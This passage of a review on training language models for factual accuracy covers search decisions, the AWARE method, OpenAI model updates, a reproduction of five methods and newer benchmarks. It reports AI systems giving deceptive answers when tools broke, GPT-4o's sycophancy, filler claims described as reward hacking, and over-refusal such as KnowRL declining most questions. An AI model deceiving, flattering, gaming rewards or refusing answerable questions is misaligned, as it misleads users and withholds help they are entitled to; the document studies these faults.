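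A model also has to know when to search, because searching takes time and money. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and the model is 60% sure that Varnesse was born in 1871. Answering from memory would earn 0.2 points on average. If a search would raise its chance of being right to 90%, it would average 0.8 points, so searching is worthwhile if the time and money it takes are worth less than 0.6 points. But a model that is 98% sure of the misprinted 1874 would expect 0.96 points from answering from memory, so it would skip the search even though its answer is wrong. Accurate confidence is therefore still useful in a model with a search engine.

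Neither CalibraRL nor AWA-RL directly trains a model to decide whether to search or answer from memory. CalibraRL always supplies the passages, and AWA-RL's reward doesn't penalize searches, so its agent has no incentive to skip them.

Search tools also fail. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks in which the tools were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. This kind of training helps more with missing sources than with wrong ones, because a broken tool returns an error that the model can learn to report. The obituary with the wrong age looks just like a correct one unless the model compares it with other records.

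## Keeping the model helpful

A model trained to check its sources and express uncertainty still has to write poems, fix code and keep to the length the user asked for. Developers therefore have to combine factuality training with helpfulness training, and either can undo the other.

### Four ways to combine the two aims

Some methods sort the prompts and train each kind differently. FLAME applies its factual preference pairs only to instructions that call for facts. A factual reward can distort responses to other prompts. If a developer used FactGRPO's support term on requests for birthday poems, a poem with no checkable claims would earn 0 and one that mentions Varnesse's nationality would earn 0.5. The model would then learn to put encyclopedia facts in its poems. Sorting avoids this, but many requests call for both facts and creative writing. An after-dinner speech about Varnesse needs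 jokes and the right birth year, and a program that labels it creative writing will leave the year unchecked.

Adding the rewards together avoids the need to sort. Every answer gets a helpfulness score H and a factuality score F, and the model trains on

$$R = H + \lambda F$$

where λ sets how much factuality counts. Suppose a full biography with a wrong birth year scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for factuality, and a short, correct one scores 0.5 and 1. The short one wins only if λ is above 0.75. Whatever value the developer picks, enough extra helpfulness can make up for a false claim.

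A well-chosen sum of rewards can still work with little loss, as in FactGRPO, where the relevance bonus lowered precision very little. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with fixed weights in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, where they trained a small model to follow instructions while a verifier discouraged harmful answers. With a weight of 0.1 on the verifier's signal, the model stayed harmful. With a weight of 10, training became unstable, the answers got much worse, and the model still wasn't reliably safe. A weight somewhere in that wide range might have done better, and the test concerned harmful answers rather than false ones.

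Training in sequence is the simplest to organize. Each stage can use its own data and algorithm, and a developer can add a factuality stage to a finished chat model. But the last stage tends to undo the effects of earlier ones, as it did when reasoning RL eliminated refusals and when DPO for precision made answers worse overall.

For this reason, developers usually limit how far the later stage can change the model. Binary RAR's drift penalty, for example, preserved most of the model's other skills without a separate reward for helpfulness.

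The limit also preserves faults. Bhatt and colleagues tested a constrained form of DPO that holds the model close to a safe reference model, most tightly on the second to fifth tokens of each answer. When the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 18.5% of dangerous requests, the lowest rate of any method they tried. With 40% harmful examples in the data, the rate rose to 68.3%. Its answers to ordinary instructions also scored about five points below those of plain fine-tuning, so the limit interfered with learning the task. A limit on the first few tokens would probably do even less for factuality, because refusals begin in those tokens, whereas a factual error such as a wrong birth year can come anywhere in a biography.

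A factuality stage with a drift limit is probably the best default for a developer who already has a good chat model. The developer can add a relevance reward if the answers start to go off topic. This approach is less suitable for adapting a model to a new task, because the model is supposed to change.

### AWARE: adapting a model without more hallucination

Bhatt and colleagues designed their own method, AWARE (Adaptive Weighted Alignment Regularization), for this situation. The developer has example answers for a new task and wants the model to learn from them without starting to make things up. AWARE combines SFT on the examples with a reward from a verifier, and adjusts the balance for each example:

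1. The model writes four answers to the instruction.
2. A separate language model scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the instruction calls for facts, it compares the answer with the central fact in the example answer, and marks down answers that omit, contradict or invent it. If the instruction is open-ended, it scores relevance and coherence.
3. The average score μ and the spread σ determine a number β, the share of the training signal that comes from the verifier. The rest comes from imitating the example answer.
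4. If the average is below 0.3 and the spread below 0.15, the model has failed consistently. AWARE then drops the example answer and trains the model to decline, in words that the verifier suggests for that request.

The update for one example pushes the weights in the direction

$$(1-\beta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\lambda\beta\,\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\hat{y}_i\mid x)$$

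Here y is the example answer, ŷ₁ to ŷ₄ are the model's own answers, and each ∇log π is the change to the weights that would make that text more probable. A_i is answer i's score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores, as in GRPO. Bhatt and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens, because otherwise long answers would change the weights more and the model would become wordier.

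The formula they give for the balance is

$$\beta = (1-\gamma e^{-\sigma})(1-\mu^{\rho})$$

with γ at 3 and ρ at 2. This can't be quite what they ran. Scores between 0 and 1 never have a spread above 0.5, so the first bracket would always be negative, although β is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Moving γ into the exponent, to make the first bracket 1 − e^{−γσ}, gives roughly the behavior that they describe.

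With that correction, suppose the new task is answering museum visitors' questions, and one example answer gives Varnesse's birth year as 1871. If all four of the model's answers say 1871, β is 0 and the model imitates the example. If two are right and two are wrong, β is 0.58, and more than half of the signal comes from rewarding the right answers over the wrong ones. If all four are wrong, the model learns to say that it doesn't know instead of memorizing 1871. The verifier would provide no training signal in that last case, because four equal scores make every A_i zero.

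This addresses the problem that unfamiliar facts cause in SFT. AWARE samples from the current model, so its labels can't go out of date as they do in R-Tuning. However, the verifier checks only the central fact, so if the example answer also names Varnesse's herbarium, the model learns to imitate that too, whether or not it has that fact.

Bhatt and colleagues tested AWARE on Llama 3.2 3B with two instruction sets, the general Alpaca and the biomedical BioInstruct. They measured hallucination with long-answer questions chosen to be outside the model's knowledge. They compared AWARE with plain fine-tuning of a small part of the weights, R-Tuning, UFT (an RLHF-based method), and GRPO with TruthRL's three rewards. "Task score" is a GPT-based judge's rating of how correct and faithful the answers to the new task are. The abstention columns are 100% minus the published shares of truthful and hallucinated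 answers.

| | Alpaca: task score | Truthful | Hallucinated | Abstained | BioInstruct: task score | Truthful | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.2 | 34.4% | 27.1% | 38.5% | 68.5 | 36.2% | 29.5% | 34.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 75.8 | 36.7% | 31.2% | 32.1% | 76.3 | 38.3% | 33.8% | 27.9% |
| R-Tuning | 73.3 | 45.3% | 14.8% | 39.9% | 73.9 | 47.3% | 15.8% | 36.9% |
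| UFT | 74.2 | 47.2% | 14.7% | 38.1% | 74.8 | 45.8% | 14.1% | 40.1% |
| TruthRL rewards | 75.4 | 48.7% | 14.1% | 37.2% | 76.1 | 47.5% | 13.7% | 38.8% |
| AWARE | 76.7 | 50.3% | 12.5% | 37.2% | 76.9 | 51.2% | 12.2% | 36.6% |

Plain fine-tuning made the model better at the task but worse at abstaining when it didn't know the answer. Out of every hundred questions, it answered about six more, getting about four of those wrong and two right. AWARE improved task performance slightly more than plain fine-tuning did and reduced hallucination by about 60%.

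Most of that gain is also possible with the TruthRL rewards, which cut hallucination by more than half while lowering the task score by less than half a point. AWARE beats them by one to four points on every measure. It's unclear where the extra truthful answers came from. If the questions were outside the model's knowledge, training in caution should have turned wrong answers into refusals, but AWARE abstained about as often as the starting model and got about 15 more questions right in every hundred. Perhaps the model knew the answers to some of the selected questions, or perhaps the verifier accepted some vague answers as truthful.

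The paper measures task quality by the judge's score for correctness and by similarity in meaning to the example answer. The results show that AWARE's answers were correct and resembled the examples, but not that people would choose them, which is the sense of helpfulness that RLHF uses. AWARE also needs four extra answers and four verdicts for every training example. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this overhead and the method's dependence on a good verifier.

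### What a user would notice

The most obvious harm to helpfulness is a refusal when the model could have answered, such as Recall Rewrite's refusal to describe the drug Lovenox. AWARE can cause such refusals by chance, because it judges what the model knows from four attempts. If the model gets a question right half the time, all four attempts will fail about 6% of the time, and AWARE will then train the model to refuse it. For a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, the figure is 41%, though most users would be better off with a refusal there.

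Vague answers are harder to notice, and many verifiers accept them. But AWARE's verifier gives lower scores to answers that leave out the central fact, which is a sensible precaution if the developer has an example answer to compare with.

Shorter answers are sometimes what the user wants. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach in San Francisco after work without getting soaked. The older GPT-5.5 Instant replied with a list covering rain, wind, temperature and coastal mist. GPT-5.6 Sol replied in a few sentences that it wouldn't rain but there would be a headwind. OpenAI considers the second answer stronger, and it does answer the question better. However, it left out an official warning, mentioned in the first answer, that was in effect for high surf and rip currents at the beach. The warning may not matter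 for the ride, but it would matter if the user planned to swim afterwards.

Users have complained that some recent models leave out detail. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes Reddit users who called GPT-6 "horrendous with its over-summarizations". A few comments from people who are losing a favorite model are weak evidence, and nothing connects the summarizing to factuality training.

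Tests of open-ended answers tend to err in the other direction and reward length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the same update, longer answers score better on HealthBench, a set of health questions, partly because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers at the same rate. Without a correction like this, making a model more concise lowers its score even if its answers are just as good.

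### When general tuning changes accuracy

Factual accuracy can also change when a developer is mainly trying to change a model's manner. OpenAI has published results for several such updates but has said little about how it trained the models. The system card's training section lists broad sources of data and how OpenAI filters them, but gives no rewards, weights or order of stages. The cases below therefore show how accuracy changed after an update, but not which part of the training was responsible.

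OpenAI did give a cause for one of them. In April 2025 it withdrew an update of GPT-4o that it admitted was sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to Infobae (2026), users shared screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote, and one Reddit user described it endorsing a decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, and that the model had drifted towards insincere support.

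A thumbs-up is a purer form of the preference signal in RLHF, since it records whether the user liked the answer at that moment. If someone tells the model that Varnesse was born in 1874 and asks for a caption, the pleasing answer repeats the year. This preference extends beyond one product. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science*, in which 11 models took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more certain that they were right. A model trained on their approval would learn to flatter. The GPT-4o episode is less useful as evidence about factual errors, because accounts of it don't include error rates.

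By contrast, OpenAI tuned the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat, to give more direct answers with less formatting and unneeded detail, and to correct users when agreeing with them wouldn't help. It also reported that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, which the update replaced, on an internal test of high-stakes financial, medical and legal prompts. The system card gives a reduction of roughly 60% across three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and the high-stakes prompts. A language model with web access graded the answers. Because OpenAI chose hard prompts, the results don't measure how often ordinary users see an error.

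Shorter answers contain fewer claims, so brevity alone could explain part of such a gain, but not a large part here. On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. If answers made a fifth fewer claims, each as likely to be wrong as before, the share of answers with an error would fall by a fifth at most. The model's HealthBench score also rose slightly, from 50.9 to 52.1, before any adjustment for length.

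Directness and accuracy therefore improved together, but the comparison is between two different models. OpenAI describes the new one as more capable and credits part of the gain to better use of the sources it finds. Comparing the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the July version, which OpenAI kept for its Work and Codex products, would be a better test of the tuning. Keeping two versions also avoids a compromise, since the chat model can be brief without affecting the one that writes code. GPT-5.5 Instant, the new model's predecessor, had also improved in both ways. The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* reports that it gave tighter answers than GPT-5.3 Instant and, in OpenAI's tests, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-risk prompts.

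GPT-6 Luna shows that the two don't always go together. OpenAI brought this model to ChatGPT's free and Go plans on 7 October 2026, and updated it on 29 October to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card shows higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six measures, though still lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. The addendum shows the error rates only in a chart, with no figures in the text. It does give figures for health:

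| | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The HealthBench scores are already adjusted for length. At the rate OpenAI used in August, an answer 391 characters shorter would gain about 2.3 points. Even with that adjustment, the main score fell by 2.2 points. The drop on MentalHealthBench is about three times the standard error OpenAI gives for the new version, so it probably isn't noise.

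Six worse results out of six is less decisive than it sounds. In August, OpenAI reported the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with an error on each of three sets of prompts. If the October measures are the same, the two rates for each set describe the same answers. The increase in the share of answers with an error would still matter, because shorter answers should contain fewer errors each. For that share to rise, individual claims must have become noticeably less reliable.

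This is a better comparison than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI released the two versions of the same model three weeks apart. It also suggests that removing flattery doesn't by itself make a model more accurate. Brevity might have caused the errors by removing qualifications. For example, the accurate answer "Most records give 1871, but one obituary implies 1874" could be shortened to "Varnesse was born in 1874", which leaves out the date most records give. The new training may also have made the model check fewer sources, or weakened something that earlier factuality training had taught it. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by repeating the update without the reward for brevity, if there was one.

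## Judging whether the training worked

Papers on factuality training often publish fewer measurements than OpenAI did for GPT-6 Luna, and a headline figure can improve while the model gets worse. To judge whether the training worked, a reader needs at least:

- the shares of short questions that the model gets right, gets wrong and declines
- factual precision on long answers, along with the number of claims per answer
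- how many of those claims are relevant to the question
- a test of other skills, such as mathematics or following instructions
- the same figures for the untrained model, from the same test run

### How each figure misleads alone

The share of right answers doesn't show how much a model guesses. When Amatya and colleagues tested five methods on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the model trained with FactGRPO got 5.2% right, up from 3.4% before training. It also got 53% wrong, up from 15%, because it declined half as many questions as before.

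Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite flaw. The released KnowRL model scored 5.7% on this measure over 500 SimpleQA questions, and its starting model scored 2.0%. But the starting model attempted 449 questions and got nine right, while the KnowRL model attempted 35 and got two right. Its wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which many users would welcome, but the published score makes it look as if the model had gained knowledge.

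A low share of wrong answers doesn't by itself show that the training worked, since a model that declines every question makes no errors. Precision has the same weakness on long answers, because a model can raise it by making fewer claims. The model trained with FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37%, but averaged only 0.6 claims per biography.

Precision also doesn't measure what a model leaves out. For *LLMPEDIA* (2026), researchers had three families of models write an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles from memory and checked a sample claim by claim. They concluded that models fail mainly by leaving things out, not by getting them wrong.

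Developers who test only factual accuracy can miss damage to other skills. R-Tuning, for example, made a model refuse most school mathematics problems. A developer who takes the baseline from an old paper may also mistake a change in the test for an effect of training. Switching to the current (2026) version of LongFact, the question set that FactAlign uses, shifted scores by about 19 points for identical models.

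### Rebuilding five methods

Amatya and colleagues' October 2026 reproduction covers FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. FAITH, by Dong and colleagues, samples several answers to a question to estimate whether the model knows the fact, then adds that estimate to the prompt. PPO then trains the model with rewards from −2 to +2 that depend on the estimate, and a final stage corrects answers using retrieved documents.

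The original teams used different starting models, training data, test questions and measures, so nobody could compare their gains. Amatya and colleagues therefore tested each method twice. They first rebuilt it in its own setup, using the original code, data and models where available. They then applied all five methods to the same starting model and ran the same tests on each trained version.

The table shows the main results from the original setups. Alpaca-Fact is a set of 253 fact-seeking requests taken from AlpacaEval.

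| | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: biography precision, compared with ordinary SFT and DPO | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME: AlpacaEval win rate against ordinary SFT and DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained on Gemma-2B: F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO: biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
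| FactGRPO: Alpaca-Fact precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FactGRPO: supported claims per Alpaca-Fact answer | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |
| FAITH without its final stage: precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

In a replication, FLAME's gain in accuracy over ordinary DPO was about half its published size. Most of the gain came from avoiding a loss, since ordinary DPO lowered biography precision from 53.9% after ordinary SFT to 51.6%, while FLAME ended at 54.2%. The replication did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. The judge preferred FLAME's answers to the ordinary model's only 37.7% of the time. Lin and colleagues never released their reward models, and OpenAI has retired the judge they used, so the replication's substitutes may explain part of the difference from the published results.

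The failed retraining of FactAlign left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. They had already found that the method loses its gain without that data. The model they released, however, beat its starting model by 2.7 points in a paired test on 190 prompts, with 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. That is the clearest success in the study, though it is smaller than the 7.3-point gain they had published for the same starting model on the older questions.

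KnowRL was very sensitive to its training settings. The released code uses a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. Four runs that either used the higher rate or skipped the preliminary SFT stage refused 97% to 100% of training questions, while a run with the preliminary stage and the paper's rate refused about 0.2%. The released model refuses 93% of SimpleQA questions, whereas Ren and colleagues had reported 41% on a smaller sample. Since KnowRL rewards refusals, a collapse into refusing hard questions isn't surprising. The researchers also found a formatting bug that roughly halved the number of facts reaching the reward's fact-checker, but fixing it didn't prevent the collapse.

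The FactGRPO run used 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, and the reward hardly moved. Before evaluating it, Amatya and colleagues predicted a gain far below the published one. They describe the run as a test of what a tenth of the training budget can do, rather than a test of the method.

They also had to leave out FAITH's final stage, which looks things up, because its data weren't available at the time. The complete system's published gain is about ten points and the version without that stage gained 1.2, so nearly nine tenths of the published improvement came from the missing stage. The rebuilt model almost never refused to answer, although by its own estimates between 17% and 56% of the questions were unknown to it.

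### One model, the same tests

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues started every method from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Each method kept its own supervised stage and training data. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones against web search results.

The table's shares of wrong SimpleQA answers are 100% minus the other two shares. The last column shows precision after a language model removed claims irrelevant to the request.

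| | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right | Claims per biography | Biography precision | With relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
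| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method substantially beat the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant. One was in FAITH's filtered precision, which covers almost no claims. The other was a rise of 0.017 in FactGRPO's filtered F1 score for biographies, which stops being significant when K changes from 20 to 23. KnowRL made biographies significantly less precise. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH lost about 25.

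FAITH's example answers are the short reference answers from question-answering datasets, so the model learned to write very little. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to three.

Nearly all of the differences appeared in the supervised stage. The training that followed changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and precision on long answers by less than three points. FactGRPO's score on TruthfulQA, for example, had already fallen to 23.6% before any reinforcement learning. Neither on-policy nor offline training changed the models much in these runs, which weakens the study's conclusion that the two perform alike.

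### True claims about something else

VeriScore counts any supported claim, whether or not it answers the question. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, a model trained on FactGRPO's reward without the relevance term wrote that it couldn't find much, then described Kiri Te Kanawa, a famous soprano. The answer scored 0.67 for support and 0 for relevance. Another of its answers, about a garden designer it lacked information about, scored 0.93 for support because it made general statements about garden design.

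Amatya and colleagues call these filler claims. They found them in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and showed that the reward rises with their number. They describe this as reward hacking, but the evidence that training caused it is weak. Every method that wrote at length produced filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies, and FactGRPO's 36% is at the bottom of that range. Adding the relevance term didn't measurably change the model. The reward fails to discourage filler, but the 400-step run was probably too short to show a model learning to exploit it.

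Filler still changes the results. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had the highest precision before filler was removed (62.4%, against 61.8% for the untrained model), but it fell below the untrained model afterward (47.1% against 49.1%).

### How far the score depends on the checker

Several choices that have nothing to do with training moved the scores more than any method did:

- **Evidence.** When the researchers checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision dropped from 35% to 14%. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.
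- **The recall target.** For the same biographies from the untrained model, the F1 score was 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29.
- **Claim extraction.** Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. It counted some bare song titles as claims, and it credited "was a community leader" twice because the second version had a different article before the noun.
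- **The judge.** Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades. FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.
- **Empty answers.** FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero, and 78% when the researchers left those answers out.

Two of the researchers also audited the verifier by labeling the same 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing its verdicts. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

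When the annotators agreed on a claim, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. These figures make VeriScore look better because they exclude the hard cases. The annotators agreed on only 78% of claims, and VeriScore matched one annotator on 80% of claims and the other on 75%.

VeriScore's errors are also mostly rejections of claims that the evidence supports. Annotators confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held for the untrained model's biographies, their true precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. The relevance filter also removes too much. Annotators agreed with only 55% of its removals, so filler is probably less common than the filtered scores suggest.

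Errors like these don't necessarily favor one method over another, but they add noise that could easily hide a real gain of two or three points.

### What the reproduction shows about the original papers

The common comparison, by Amatya and colleagues, was small. They used one model with 8 billion parameters, adapters instead of full training, and four English test sets. They trained with each method only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary from run to run, and they shortened some of the training considerably. Their version of FLAME also lacked its central feature, because the example answers to factual requests came from Llama 2 70B, not from the model being trained.

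KnowRL's published score is reproducible, but it mostly measures refusals. FactAlign's released model is slightly more accurate than the model it started from. FLAME's effect on accuracy looks real but modest, and its claim about helpfulness is now in doubt. The study of FactGRPO mainly shows that a tenth of the training delivers less than a tenth of the benefits, since precision rose slightly while detail fell. The main source of FAITH's improvement went untested.

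These findings show that the gains depend on details that outsiders couldn't always recover, though they don't show that the original researchers misreported their results. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about discrepancies between papers and code, and only FAITH's team had replied by publication. Amatya's group didn't test TruthRL, Binary RAR or most of the other methods from 2025 and 2026, which might do better or worse under the same treatment.

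### Current benchmarks and scores

Three newer benchmarks address some of these measurement problems. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) contains 1,000 filtered and corrected questions from the original SimpleQA and uses an improved prompt for the automatic grader. Models answer without tools, so it tests the knowledge stored in their weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro led when the benchmark launched, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but developers have since replaced all three models.

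Google's FACTS suite has separate parts for different kinds of factuality. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the part on parametric knowledge has 2,104 questions about things users commonly ask, with answers in Wikipedia. Its developers keep half of the questions private, which makes it harder to train on the test. They also selected questions that a group of open models found difficult, so a low score doesn't mean that a model gets most everyday questions wrong. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that scores on questions about images were below 50%, and that a Google model topped Google's own leaderboard. The suite also publishes a hedging rate, which helps distinguish models that are cautious from models that lack knowledge.

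AA-Omniscience, introduced in 2025 to test both recall and the ability to abstain, comes closest to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, leaves the score unchanged for a refusal, and scales the result from −100 to 100.

When it launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put three models far above that:

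| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Right answers | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement. Scores on public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models, which suggests that developers haven't gained much by training on the public ones.

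The hallucination rate in the table is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully right, including refusals and partly right answers. Combining this definition with the net scores shows that Carbon got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 at its highest setting got 68% right and 22% wrong. Carbon is the better choice for the museum label, but Fable 5.1 is better for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

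Argon's rate of 4% is hard to interpret. Its net score ranked no higher than third, so it can't have got more than about half of the questions right, and it must have declined or only partly answered most of the others. The rate can also rise when a model learns new facts. Fable 5.1's rate would be about 69%. If it learned the answers to all the questions it hadn't attempted or had partly answered, its rate would rise to 100% without any new errors, because only wrong answers would remain in the denominator.

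Even so, general leaderboards that influence developers are starting to include measures like this. According to Raschka, who writes about machine learning, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives 10% of its weight to correct answers on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

### Invented references

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, covered by *Nature* in November 2026, in which the newest language models never or almost never cited a nonexistent source. The researchers took 50 widely cited traits of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and ran the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them.

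The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review. Its prompts came from well-known papers, and developers could have used those papers to find and fix the faults they describe, so the results may overstate how well the models do in everyday use. Newer models also did worse in some respects, approving of users' preferences more often and favoring their own writing more strongly.

Fake references are becoming more common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao et al., 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. *Nature* (2026) reported a sharp rise in untraceable references across nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences.

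The two findings are compatible. Total errors can rise while errors per answer fall if many more researchers use language models and some use old ones. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, gave both as the probable explanation. Zhao and colleagues' estimate also covers 2025, before many of the tested models existed.

### Training, scale, reasoning or search

An improvement can be credited to factuality training only when the same model has been tested with and without it. Several controlled experiments do this, including Wei and colleagues' tests of TruthRL and the paired test of FactAlign's released model. The larger improvements come mostly from models declining questions they would have got wrong, and much less often from models getting more questions right.

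Scale mainly affects how much a model knows. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 led on accuracy at the benchmark's launch because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters, and that Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) also reported that its larger models tended to be more factual.

Storing more facts doesn't always make a model answer more questions correctly, because it may fail to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the bottleneck, and introduces a benchmark called WikiProfile to distinguish missing facts from failed recall. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, it has two questions that test whether the model has stored the fact, four that test whether it can answer directly, and four multiple-choice questions. A developer could run it before and after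 factuality training. If only the direct answers improved, the training had taught the model to use facts it had already stored.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Earlier reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary chat models, and Fable 5.1's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was only one point higher at its highest reasoning setting than at the next highest. Search has a large, well-documented effect when a model knows little, as OpenAI's tests of biographies with and without browsing showed.

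For commercial models, outsiders can't separate these causes. OpenAI reported in its July card that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged, and repeated the flagged errors much less often. The second result is weak evidence of progress, since even an equally unreliable model would tend to make different mistakes. OpenAI also had both models rewrite the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations, and reported a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty. Honesty training tries to remove this habit, but OpenAI doesn't link the fall to any part of the training in the card.
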